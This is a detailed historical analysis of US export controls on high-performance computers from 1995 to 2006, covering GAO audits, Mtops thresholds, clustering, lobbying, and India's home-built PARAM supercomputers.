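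GAO's other major criticism was that nobody had assessed what foreign countries would do with the computers. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how countries of concern could use the computers to design nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department said this information played no part in the decision. The Defense Department did no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Agencies instead assigned countries to tiers by six criteria, including their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States. Agencies could use these criteria to decide which countries deserved stricter treatment, but not how many Mtops to allow them.

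### How the author and the departments replied

According to GAO's witnesses, the 1995 study lacked figures for how many computers were installed at each performance level, but its researchers thought their information was sufficient for their theoretical approach. Jeffrey Phillips of GAO testified that they admitted they had not met the terms of their own definition of "uncontrollable" when they applied it to computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. This is a serious concession, though it comes from the auditors' account of the conversation.

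Reinsch defended the study by saying that its authors had seen confidential sales data that companies would not let them publish. That data may have made their judgment better than the published evidence suggested. But they had set out to create a procedure that anyone could check and repeat, and outsiders could not check confidential data.

He also argued that the best evidence was the market, which by 1998 had developed much as the study predicted. This is a good defence of the forecast, but it does not show that officials had enough evidence in 1995, when they had to decide whether to believe it.

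The Defense Department replied that it had taken the security risks into account and that the study was "just one of many inputs". Johnson remarked that a person can "consider" something for 30 seconds and move on. GAO had asked to see the other inputs and received an intelligence ranking of countries by their general proliferation activity, a technical study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and references to military analyses that seemed to overlap with the Stanford work. Officials also mentioned an internet search but had not kept the results.

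In 1999 the Cox Committee, a House committee that investigated China's acquisition of American technology, repeated GAO's objections to the 1995 study in nearly the same words, so it does not independently confirm them. Its account of the Institute for Defense Analyses study is more useful because that study dealt with clusters. In August 1995 the institute concluded that buyers could partly get around limits of 10,000 to 20,000 Mtops by combining slower processors. It expected that by 1996 a user could connect systems totalling 40,000 to 80,000 Mtops and, after six months to a year of work, match a single 20,000-Mtops computer on a particular problem.

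The committee complained that the institute offered only four articles in support of the estimate and had kept no other documentation. Still, the estimate holds up fairly well. It implies that a cluster needs two to four times the theoretical speed of a single machine, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory estimated about three in 2000. The government therefore had a numerical warning about clusters before it adopted the 1996 rules, but Phillips testified that the study did not seem to have been a major part of the decision.

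### Who else sold fast computers

For a companion report in 1998, GAO investigated whether tier 3 countries could buy comparable computers elsewhere. Under the legal test it used, goods have foreign availability if buyers can get them without restriction from sources outside the United States, in sufficient quality and quantity to make American controls ineffective. GAO's staff met manufacturers in France, Germany and Britain, collected data from three Japanese companies, and interviewed American firms and their overseas subsidiaries.

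| Source | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Subsidiaries of American companies | Dominated sales abroad, but had to follow American rules |
| Three Japanese companies | Two reported no sales to tier 3; Fujitsu gave some figures only by region |
| One German company | A small number of sales above 2,000 Mtops to tier 3 |
| One British company | Could build such computers, but had never sold one outside the European Union |
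| China, India and Russia | Built small numbers of less powerful computers, mostly believed to reach about 2,000 to 2,500 Mtops |

Japan and Germany had export limits similar to the American ones, and no American company reported losing a sale in tier 3 to a foreign competitor. GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 Mtops were not readily available to tier 3 countries from foreign sources without restriction.

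The survey was less informative about American computers that had already been exported. About 72 per cent of the 3,967 high-performance computers exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to the 28 countries in tier 1, mostly close allies, to which exports needed no licence. Foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on reselling these machines. GAO could not establish whether any had been passed on improperly.

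The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated "Cold War concept". GAO replied that the department's own March 1998 annual report to Congress had described foreign availability as the key to effective controls. Reinsch told senators that GAO had "probably provided the right answer to the wrong question". He said China did not need an industry that could compete with IBM, because four, five or perhaps ten computers would meet many of its weapons needs. He also argued that the debate should be about chips rather than finished computers, since there were many ways to put chips together.

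His point about quantity is convincing. A test of whether foreign companies could undercut American controls on a commercial scale may miss a supply that is tiny but enough for a weapons laboratory.

### Finished machines and parts

GAO's findings can be applied together to a hypothetical Indian laboratory that wanted 10,000 Mtops in 1998. Judging by the survey, it could not easily have bought such a computer from a German or Japanese company without someone's permission. But GAO noted in the same year that a PC with a 350 MHz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 Mtops, far below any limit that applied to India. The ratings of 25 such PCs add up to more than 10,000 Mtops. With Livermore's discount of about three, the laboratory would need 74, provided that its problem could be divided well among them.

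None of this would have counted as foreign availability, because the PCs might all have come from American companies and no foreign supplier would have sold a finished high-performance computer. The 1998 survey and the 2000 finding about clusters can therefore both be true.

In February 2000 GAO told the Senate Armed Services Committee that exporters could send processors of up to 3,500 Mtops directly to civilian users in China and Russia. Most other parts for computers with four or eight processors were also uncontrolled. Because the suppliers were mainly American, the United States in principle had considerable power over the market, but using it against clusters would have meant restricting ordinary parts that the government had chosen not to control. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had made a similar point to GAO in 1998, saying that the United States helped create foreign availability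 by transferring computers and computer parts.

GAO changed its position on rating computers by their highest attainable performance, a remedy the second Stanford study suggested. In 1998 it said this would make them "controllable again". Its witnesses told senators that year that experts disagreed about how mature clustering was, and that the Stanford authors did not think clustering should determine the limits. However, Avalon, a cluster, had already ranked 314th among the world's fastest computers that June. By 2000 GAO was reporting the objection that users could defeat the rating method by linking computers after delivery.

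GAO also accepted less evidence in 2000 than it had demanded of Goodman and colleagues. It showed that people had built fast clusters from uncontrolled parts and that laboratory experts thought China and India had the necessary skills. It did not estimate what controlling the parts would cost, or show that a weapons programme in a country of concern was using a cluster for important work. The evidence is still strong, because anyone could inspect a working cluster, whereas the number of computers that had leaked in 1995 was a guess. But it proves only that buyers could exceed the limits on paper, not that the controls had stopped hindering military projects altogether.

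### The President's reasons for raising the limits

A 1997 law required the President to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the tier 3 limits. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all potential military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO found the reports of February and August 2000 inadequate on all three points.

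The August report explained that the new limit of 28,000 Mtops was based on what the computer industry expected to sell. Computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 Mtops were due to be widely available in early 2001, so the administration set the limit slightly higher. The report mentioned that buyers could build low-cost systems by clustering, but not that clusters had already passed the new limit.

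On military uses, the August report named only 22 of the 172 applications that the Stanford catalogue listed up to the new limit. The responsible Defense Department agency had drawn on three of the catalogue's ten categories and said it lacked the resources for an independent review. The 150 omissions are good evidence that the report did not meet the legal requirement to cover every potential use, but they are a poor measure of what the United States was giving away, because the catalogue does not record minimum requirements. The Defense Department replied that it had given examples to illustrate uses that were "almost ubiquitous".

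The security assessment was even weaker. The administration said there was little danger that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries would divert fast computers to useful military work. Officials told GAO that this statement came from the 1998 Stanford study, although its authors had been unable to assess the question. The report also left out India, even though some Indian organisations on the government's list of risky buyers used high-performance computing for military purposes.

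In February 2000, Livermore's analysts had written more bluntly that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security" and that it was inconsistent to control single computers at levels clusters had already exceeded. They added that universities around the world taught the programming methods. Other specialists cautioned that limits on single machines could still be effective for applications that clusters handled badly, such as battlefield systems needing rapid answers.

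GAO also criticized the Mtops rating itself. In December 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, though they still thought the rating worked for a single computing element. By 2000 the officials and company representatives GAO interviewed agreed that the rating was outdated, because it depended almost entirely on a processor's clock speed.

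### Twelve alternatives

GAO collected twelve ideas for replacing or repairing the system, but did not test whether any would work.

| Idea | How it would work | Main objection or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Require a licence for computers with, for example, eight or more | Experts disagree on what counts as a processor |
| Measure power dissipation | Compare watts per Mtops with the size of the cabinet | Equally fast computers can get different scores |
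| Use a common benchmark | Set limits by speed on a test such as Linpack | Results depend on the operating system, and designers could exploit the test |
| Index to sales | Raise limits as new chips enter mass production | Sales data may be unreliable and have no link to security |
| Index to the Top500 | Require a licence for computers fast enough to make the list, or a higher rank on it | GAO recorded none |
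| Tag and monitor computers remotely | Have exported machines report back to the United States | Owners could tamper with the device |
| Rate attainable performance | Assume that the owner will install every possible processor | Owners can still link several computers |
| Raise limits to cluster level | Release single computers up to the speed that clusters reach | Critics saw no consistent way to choose the level |
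| Control software | Keep military programs from running on unauthorised machines | Owners already protect sensitive programs, and much other software is free |
| Control interconnects | Restrict switches, network cards and related equipment | Suppliers around the world sell them cheaply |
| Control by memory bandwidth | Restrict computers that move data quickly between memory and processor | The Defense Department was still studying it |
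| Develop countermeasures | Prepare the military for opponents with better computers | Does not restrict access |

The Commerce Department's advisory committee had studied the first three, all new ways to rate a machine. None would have dealt with clusters. For instance, under a limit of eight processors, a buyer could still order any number of four-processor computers and connect them.

The indexing schemes would have kept limits up to date but would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster. Under a proposal from Sandia National Laboratories, the Commerce Department would check every six months which American processors had entered mass production, and set the limit for computers at a multiple of one processor's performance. A company might first have to sell 100, 500 or more units of a new computer in the United States to show that it was a genuine commercial product. A limit tied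 to the Top500 list would have reflected the progress of clusters, which the list included. But if that limit had been the speed of the 500th computer in June 1998, Avalon's builders would already have exceeded it with uncontrolled parts.

Remote monitoring would have covered only tagged computers, so a laboratory that wanted to hide its work could have used untagged PCs. Monitoring would also have needed the owner's cooperation, might have put off legitimate customers, and could not have shown what a program was for.

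Controlling interconnects was the only proposal aimed directly at the construction of clusters. Officials and industry representatives thought ordinary network equipment would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some high-end products were more promising candidates because their designs were proprietary and customers still needed the maker's support. Controlling them might have kept buyers from building the best clusters, but not ones like Avalon, which used Fast Ethernet.

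Software controls could have helped where a particular military program was hard to replace. The Defense Department was beginning to consider programs that would run on only one type of machine or destroy themselves if someone tampered with them, but these measures would not have restricted Linux or programs that foreign laboratories wrote themselves.

Raising the limits to 50,000 to 70,000 Mtops would have removed the inconsistency that Livermore's analysts complained about. But if the 70,000 figure is a theoretical total, Livermore's discount makes such a cluster only about as useful as a purpose-built parallel computer of 23,000 Mtops. The new limit would then have removed controls on single computers up to three times as useful as the cluster. Goodman and colleagues refused in 1995 to let clusters set the lower bound for the same reason.

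The memory-bandwidth proposal avoided this problem by leaving clusters alone and restricting the machines they could not replace, which were specialised supercomputers made by companies such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu. Industry experts estimated the market for these at about 300 machines a year, near the low end of the range in which makers said they could keep track of their products. Of the twelve ideas, this one best fits the reasoning of the controllability studies, although it would have protected only military problems that could not be divided among clustered computers.

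GAO recommended that a panel of experts compare the costs, benefits and feasibility of all the options, and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures it needed. The Energy Department supported the panel. Commerce and Defense generally accepted GAO's findings about clusters and the Mtops rating, but said that existing reviews made the panel unnecessary. Commerce added that the best countermeasure was to preserve the American military's access to advanced computers. When GAO asked both departments for evidence of a comprehensive review, they provided none, so GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring both the panel and the countermeasures study.

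## The policy record: how the studies moved the thresholds, 1996 to 2006

President Clinton announced new computer export limits in October 1995, a month before Stanford published *Building on the Basics*. The researchers had finished their interviews in July, so the departments that paid for the study probably knew its findings by October. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), which put the limits into force, gives two main reasons for them: computers of up to 7,000 Mtops would become widely available within two years, and computers of 10,000 Mtops or more had a significant number of strategic uses.

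This was essentially the study's reasoning, with a lower bound from the market and an upper bound from military applications. The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, which included China, was 7,000 Mtops, one of the levels the study had favoured. Under the 1994 rule, sales to China had needed a licence above 260 Mtops, so the new civilian limit was 27 times the old one. Even the limit for military buyers, 2,000 Mtops, was almost eight times the old one, though it was too low to enforce by the study's analysis.

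The Commerce Department then issued far fewer licences for high-performance computers. According to GAO, the number fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, while applications fell from 459 to 125. Over the same period, yearly exports of these computers rose from 301 to 3,330, even though the 1995 count included machines from 1,500 Mtops up and the 1997 count only those from 2,000 up. Exports to tier 3 countries rose from 25 to 171.

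These figures overstate how much control the government gave up. In fiscal 1995 the department refused only one application, although exporters withdrew others. It would probably have approved most of the sales that no longer needed a licence. The department mainly lost the chance to review each sale beforehand, and Congress soon demanded that it resume some of those reviews.

### The defence act for fiscal 1998

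In 1997 it emerged that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military organisation had obtained American high-performance computers without a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that a Hong Kong distributor reportedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. The machine went back to the United States that November.

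The same month, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which added four requirements for tier 3:

- Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 Mtops. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.
- The Commerce Department had to check on every such computer after shipment.
- The President had to send Congress a report justifying any increase in the notification level, then wait six months.
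- The President had to give 120 days' notice before moving a country out of tier 3.

Most of the 938 proposed exports that companies reported in advance went ahead, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. GAO also found that officials fell behind on the legally required checks from the start, completing 104 of 390 in fiscal 1998 and reporting no problems in those 104. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding in China, where the government decided when inspectors could visit. Some were for computers that were no longer fast enough to need controls.

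The six-month wait was poorly suited to the computer market. In February 2000 the President decided to raise the notification level to 12,500 Mtops, but the change did not take effect until 14 August. Eleven days before that, the White House had announced a further increase to 28,000 Mtops. Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October.

### From military need to the next processor

The civilian limit of 7,000 Mtops stayed in place until July 1999, more than two years longer than the 1995 study had projected. The government then raised the tier 3 limits five times in two and a half years.

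| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (Mtops) | Limit for military buyers (Mtops) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Computers of up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Computers of up to 6,500 were uncontrollable |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Computers of up to 12,500 were widely available |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Computers of up to 28,000 were widely available, and the limit would be enforceable for six months |
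| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Relatively unskilled people could network ordinary computers to this level |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available |

Tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, had a separate limit that rose from 10,000 to 45,000 before the government abolished it in January 2001.

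Between 1995 and 2002 the civilian limit doubled about every 16 months on average, close to the 18-month doubling time that Reinsch of the Commerce Department gave for chips. The late increases mostly made up for years in which the limit had not risen. In August 2000 the White House estimated that the processors in ordinary PCs had become 16 times as fast since the 1995 decision took effect, a period in which the civilian limit had risen only fourfold.

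The reasons for raising the thresholds changed more than the pace of the increases. The 1996 rule had mentioned strategic uses at 10,000 Mtops and above. Officials dropped that argument in the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), the fact sheet for the July increase, because the national security agencies had found no definite level at which computers became militarily useful. Without such a level, the threshold had no upper bound and depended only on what the market would supply.

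Officials also lowered their target for how long a limit should last, from 18 to 24 months in 1995 to at least six months from 1999 on. The 1995 study had based its lower bound on machines introduced two years earlier, but the August 2000 limit was based on a 26,000-Mtops machine that would not be widely available for months.

There was a practical case for basing limits on manufacturers' forecasts, since a limit set at the level of machines already on sale would have been out of date by the time the waiting period ended. But it meant that the government released computers from control before anyone could have lost track of them.

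The separate military limit also ended that August. It had rested on a judgment that four-processor computers were easier to get, upgrade and assemble than eight-processor ones. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000), the agencies decided that better and more widely available processors, circuit boards and operating systems had removed the difference.

Individual processors had their own limit, which rose from 1,200 to 1,900 Mtops in July 1999 and to 3,500 that November. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers*, published in February 2000, calls mass-market processors uncontrollable, for much the same reasons that Goodman and his Russian co-authors had given in 1992. By January 2002 the limit for many destinations was 12,000 Mtops. Sixteen processors at that limit add up to 192,000 Mtops, slightly more than the new limit for a complete computer. A year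 later the government stopped requiring licences for most exports of general-purpose processors, but still required them for military users in countries such as China and Russia, and for all buyers in states it accused of supporting terrorism.

### "No meaningful or effective control measures"

On 10 January 2001, ten days before leaving office, the Clinton administration gave up on the idea that limits on computer hardware could be effective. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) reports that a review begun in 1999 had found "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" that could deal with changes in technology and the market. It names the networking of large clusters as the most important challenge.

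The administration wanted to remove most hardware controls, including those for tier 3, but the 1998 act required limits in Mtops. It therefore raised the limit to 85,000 and asked Congress to repeal the relevant parts of the act. It kept a near-total embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, and its power to block a computer of any speed if the buyer was working on weapons of mass destruction.

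Officials gave reporters more detail the same day in the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001). Podesta said the figure of 85,000 came from the Defense Department, which had worked out what "relatively unskilled individuals" could easily achieve by networking uncontrolled computers. When asked what that meant in PCs, Reinsch said 32 Pentium IIIs.

The department appears to have based the limit of 85,000 Mtops on the theoretical rating of a 32-processor cluster. Under the CTP formula, 32 equal processors rate 1 + (31 × 0.75) = 24.25 times as much as one. Dividing 85,000 by 24.25 gives about 3,500 Mtops per processor, which is in the range GAO reported for the fastest mass-market chips of 2000. If the department did use this rating, the limit released single computers that were considerably more useful than the 32 PCs.

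The administration proposed to protect military software instead. A reporter asked why this would be easier, when software crosses borders more readily than computers. Deputy Defense Secretary Rudy de Leon replied that the programs were highly specialised, drew on classified test data and needed skilled people to run them. His answer was reasonable for nuclear weapons codes, but the government already restricted those, and Podesta said it had no plans to widen the definition of restricted software. The proposal mainly added money for technical protection and an effort to make companies more aware of the existing rules.

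### Two studies and a divided government

Two expert reports that spring, both summarised by McLoughlin and Fergusson, supported the administration's view. In *Export Control of High Performance Computing* (February 2001), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, recommended dropping Mtops and argued that controls on software worked better. *Computer Exports and National Security in a Global Era*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further and called for abolishing the controls. It concluded that neither Mtops nor any other single measure could describe a system's performance, because a high-performance computer was often no longer a single product.

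GAO cites an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that concluded a cluster's capabilities were not comparable to those of a single high-performance computer, but the State Department held that clustering had made such computers impossible to control effectively. Both could be right, depending on the program being run.

In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency also provided an estimate that the earlier debate had lacked. It found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 Mtops or more would significantly help Chinese designers examine likely gaps in their nuclear weapons programme. This is strong evidence that the computers mattered, but it does not justify the controls, because the designers could have reached that level by clustering PCs. Even after dividing a cluster's total performance by about three, as the Lawrence Livermore laboratory did, they would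 have needed PCs totalling 30,000 Mtops, less than half the size of the largest clusters reported in 1999.

In Congress, opponents of looser controls cared more about who was buying the computers. During a Senate debate in September 2001, Jon Kyl argued that "nations which threaten our security interests should not be armed by the United States". Jesse Helms objected that China had used supercomputers to improve its nuclear weapons and had sent missiles to Pakistan. Neither objection was about clustering, but a government may have reasons not to sell a rival a supercomputer even if the rival can build a worse one. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal of the 1998 act's computer provisions by 217 votes to 207.

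### Findings, forecasts and lobbying

The studies had their clearest influence in 1996, when officials adopted both a number and a line of reasoning from Goodman and colleagues. But the limit had already been rising under industry pressure before there was a study, so some increase was likely anyway. The study probably changed only the size of the increase.

The study's influence on the later limits is harder to find. It had recommended a review every year, but the limits stayed the same for almost four. In July 1999, the White House declared computers of up to 6,500 Mtops uncontrollable, a lower figure than the study had projected for 1997. The study had also treated weighing the market against military applications as essential, but officials stopped doing so just as the increases in the limits became large. They kept the idea that a government should not try to control what it cannot,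 which industry also liked for its own reasons.

The best evidence of lobbying concerns the increase to 190,000. According to GAO, the change began with an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Defense officials said industry representatives had told them that servers with 32 Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit wasn't raised. The Commerce Department did no formal study of foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

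The forecast was wrong. The President's report to Congress had named ten companies as makers of the new server, but GAO contacted them and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was producing it. Some of the others had no plans to, for lack of software and customers. Demand in sensitive countries was also small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 Mtops or more, six of them for China, and approved all but one. Defense officials told GAO that the new level was based on the market and their view of what they could control, not on the computers' military uses. They had data showing that computers of up to 190,000 Mtops met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's needs.

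The earlier increases have a less direct link to lobbying. When the limits rose in February 2000, the trade association CCIA said that it had "urged the Administration to take this step" and called the result a temporary reprieve. That doesn't establish why officials agreed. They had a good independent reason to raise the limits, since ordinary processors were getting faster and the limits had fallen behind them. In 2002 officials had much less evidence of this kind, and they raised the limits alone, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that succeeded CoCom, kept theirs at 28,000.

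The studies therefore explain much of the 1996 decision but little of what followed. Faster processors made further threshold increases hard to avoid, and manufacturers strongly influenced their timing and size.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries agreed to replace CTP with a simpler measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006. APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind scientific programs rely on. CTP also counted operations on shorter numbers, which even cheap processors could by then perform quickly for sound and video. According to the Federal Register, counting them could overstate a machine's value for science by up to a factor of two.

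Let *V* be the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and *N* that of all its other processors, both in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Then

$$APP = 0.9V + 0.3N$$

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A computer made entirely of vector processors reached it at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops, and one made of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5. The agencies based the weights on benchmark results and an analysis of applications. They described the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors as a rough approximation because the efficiency of ordinary machines varied widely.

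The new limit loosened the controls on machines with either ordinary or vector processors, but more for those with ordinary processors. If one Mtops equals one Mflops, a large shared-memory computer at the old limit of 190,000 Mtops had a peak of about 0.25 teraflops, because CTP counted each additional processor at three quarters of its speed. The new limit was about ten times as high for ordinary processors and a little over three times as high for vector processors.

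The agencies set the limit by looking at what their own departments bought and used, which machines they could still control, and what tier 3 countries could already achieve. For the last, they cited Chinese clusters of mass-market parts that had made the Top500 list. Military use was part of the reasoning, as it had been in 1996. They rejected measures that included memory or network bandwidth, because these were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data.

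The formula gives ordinary clusters low scores, but it would give the same score to a special-order parallel machine with the same processors and a much better network. Avalon, the Los Alamos cluster with 140 processors and a peak of 149.2 gigaflops, would have scored 0.045 WT, so it would have taken 17 Avalons to exceed the limit of 0.75 WT. Manufacturers exported special-order machines as single computers and needed a licence for any that scored above the limit, while a cluster's owner could still buy the PCs separately. The agencies no longer tried to prevent that. They aimed the rule at vector machines and proprietary clusters, which buyers still had to order from a few manufacturers.

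## Case histories: what India and China built when refused supercomputers

By the early 1990s, critics of American export limits argued that countries refused supercomputers would learn to build their own. India was their main example. In a March 1993 news story reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), the journalist Stuart Auerbach quoted a Cray official who said that Washington had "essentially created competition for Cray and other U.S. computer makers". Gary Milhollin, who ran an arms control group, said that someone's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell them an assault rifle. He thought India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy.

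The critics claimed that refusals caused the domestic programmes and that the home-built machines could replace the ones the United States withheld.

### The Cray that India got and the one it didn't

India began trying to buy an American supercomputer in about 1985, mainly to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150. By December 1986 the two governments had been deadlocked over safeguards for a year. India objected to US proposals for American operators and surprise inspections, which it saw as infringing its sovereignty. It also wanted a recent model, and showed interest in a Japanese machine.

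In October 1987 India accepted a Cray X-MP/14, with one processor, after asking for the two-processor X-MP/24. Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and called the deal the first American sale of such a computer to a non-Western country. The next month, a minister told the upper house of India's parliament that the United States did not consider the larger model "releasable". He added that the smaller one used identical processors and met India's needs, according to the record of his answer, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987).

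Sources disagree about when the Cray arrived. The more plausible account comes from its user, India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), which says it chose the machine in 1988 and dedicated it on 25 March 1989. Goodman and colleagues put the installation in 1986, a year before the two governments agreed on the sale.

The safeguards seem to have worked. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that the Cray stayed under direct American security until 1994. Auerbach cites Indian press reports from May 1992 that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use it for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

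Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in about 1990, but the American government spent two years arguing over how to keep the machine from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then the design was about 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer. It removed the computer's covers and used it to test spare parts.

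### PARAM

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune and gave it three years and 375 million rupees, about $12 million, to build a parallel computer with a peak of one gigaflops. Vijay Bhatkar, its first director, recalls in an interview with Katdare, in *Dr. Vijay Bhatkar*, that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked him whether India could do it. Bhatkar says he replied that he had only ever seen a picture of a Cray, but promised to finish in less time than India had spent trying to import one.

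C-DAC met its target. It had a 64-processor prototype in 1990 and delivered the full 256-processor PARAM 8000 in mid-1991, after about 300 person-years of work. The machine used transputers, processors from the British company INMOS with built-in links that let engineers connect them in large numbers. Patnaik writes in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, a survey from the mid-1990s, that C-DAC developed everything else itself and "only the chips were imported".

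Bhatkar recalls embargoes on almost everything the project needed, including chips. His account is hard to reconcile with the market for transputers. In their 1992 paper with Russian specialists, Goodman and colleagues reported that INMOS's chips had sold more than a million units and that the principal distributor had offices in India. They considered transputers very difficult to control because disabling the links was impractical.

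The next model, the PARAM 8600 of 1992, combined transputers with Intel's i860, a much faster commercial processor. Goodman and colleagues give its peak as 1.5 gigaflops with 64 processors. The PARAM 9000, which C-DAC announced in 1994, instead used processors found in Sun workstations.

On 28 March 1998 C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000. Frontline's *Towards teraflops* gives its peak speed as 100 gigaflops. C-DAC had aimed for a teraflops, ten times as much, by that year. It built the machine from Sun servers, usually with two 400 MHz processors each, and connected them with a network of its own. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar 2019), a presentation by a C-DAC director, gives the network's speed as 400 megabits per second, four times that of the Fast Ethernet in Avalon, the Los Alamos cluster of the same year.

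The PARAM 10000 was another case of aggregation. If each processor could complete two operations per cycle, a two-processor server would have rated about 1,400 Mtops, below even the 2,000-Mtops American limit for military buyers in India. The whole machine would have rated at least 30,000 Mtops, even with the CTP formula's deepest discount for large machines applied to every processor.

### Four more Indian machines

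Several other Indian institutes built parallel computers at the same time. Patnaik lists their parts and, in most cases, the speeds they reached on real programs.

| Machine | Builder | Processors | Sustained speed (Mflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000 | C-DAC | 256 transputers | 100–200 |
| PARAM 8600 | C-DAC | 16 nodes, each with an i860 and four transputers | 100–200 |
| ANUPAM | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre | 24 i860s | More than 160 |
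| PACE | ANURAG, a defence laboratory | 128 Motorola 68030s | More than 30 |
| Flosolver Mk3 | National Aerospace Laboratories | 8 i860s | More than 15 |
| CHIPPS | C-DOT, a telecommunications centre | Up to 192 nodes | Target of 200 |

The PARAM 8000 reached only 10 to 20 per cent of its theoretical peak. Intel claimed 60 Mflops for an i860, so Flosolver's eight i860 processors had a combined peak of 480 Mflops, of which they delivered about 3 per cent.

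Some published figures made the machines look more efficient than this. Eight of ANUPAM's processors multiplied large matrices at 106 Mflops, which Patnaik reports as 88 per cent efficiency. That percentage compares the speed of eight processors with eight times the speed of one, so it measures how much speed they lost by working together, not how well each one worked. The efficiency was 22 per cent when measured against a peak of 480 Mflops.

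The same confusion affects the best-known comparison with the Cray. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the machine India had agreed to buy. If 64 processors had a peak of 1.5 gigaflops, the maximum of 256 would have reached 6 gigaflops, about 28 times the roughly 210-megaflop peak of a single Cray X-MP processor. The figure probably compares the theoretical speed of the largest possible PARAM with that of the smallest Cray. A user with a weather program would have seen a much smaller advantage, if any, because vector machines generally came closer to their peaks on such work.

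The Indian machines still did useful work, and they were cheap. A PARAM cost about $350,000. Flosolver calculated the airflow around an entire aircraft in less than an hour, and the aerospace laboratory also ported a global weather model to it from the Cray. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reports that Flosolver was priced at 5 million rupees and the Cray at 200 million. The project's head said the two had the same computing power, which is doubtful given Flosolver's sustained speed.

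ANUPAM matters most for export policy because it belonged to India's main nuclear research centre. The centre's scientists estimated they needed a sustained speed of 200 Mflops, and in 1992 they began assembling a machine from standard i860 boards supplied by an Indian company. The United States had kept the Cray away from nuclear research, but the centre soon had a computer it could use without foreign supervision. Patnaik describes civilian and aerospace programs on ANUPAM and gives no evidence that anyone used it to design weapons.

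### Whether refusal caused the Indian programme

C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 more than a year before India gave up on the second Cray, so the loss of that sale can't have led to PARAM. More likely, PARAM made it easier for India to abandon the purchase.

The United States didn't refuse India its first Cray outright either. Kuvelkar's history says the United States denied India a supercomputer and India then founded C-DAC, but it leaves out the 1987 agreement and the machine that arrived in 1989. Bhatkar dates C-DAC's launch to the Maharashtrian new year in March 1988, and Patnaik dates it to that August, both after the Americans had approved the sale. Bhatkar says they agreed to sell, but on humiliating conditions.

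The delay and the conditions seem to have mattered. Patnaik, who worked at the Indian Institute of Science, names the delays in getting the Cray as a major motive for the national programme, along with a belief that India had the talent to build its own. Goodman and colleagues also mention the high price of foreign machines. Two engineers at the institute, Ghoshal and Rajaraman, wrote that they built experimental parallel computers partly because commercial ones were not available in India.

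But some of this work began before the dispute was settled. The National Aerospace Laboratories started Flosolver in 1986 and had a version with four Intel processors running the same year. Patnaik attributes the project to the laboratory's own need for a faster computer and to similar projects abroad. Engineers in many countries were building parallel machines in the 1980s because cheap microprocessors made it possible.

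The dispute probably had more effect on funding. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) quotes Roddam Narasimha, a former director of the aerospace laboratory, as saying that Flosolver was to have been India's first parallel supercomputer, "but we could not get funds for it earlier". Flosolver was a small technical project, while C-DAC had the prime minister's support and received $12 million.

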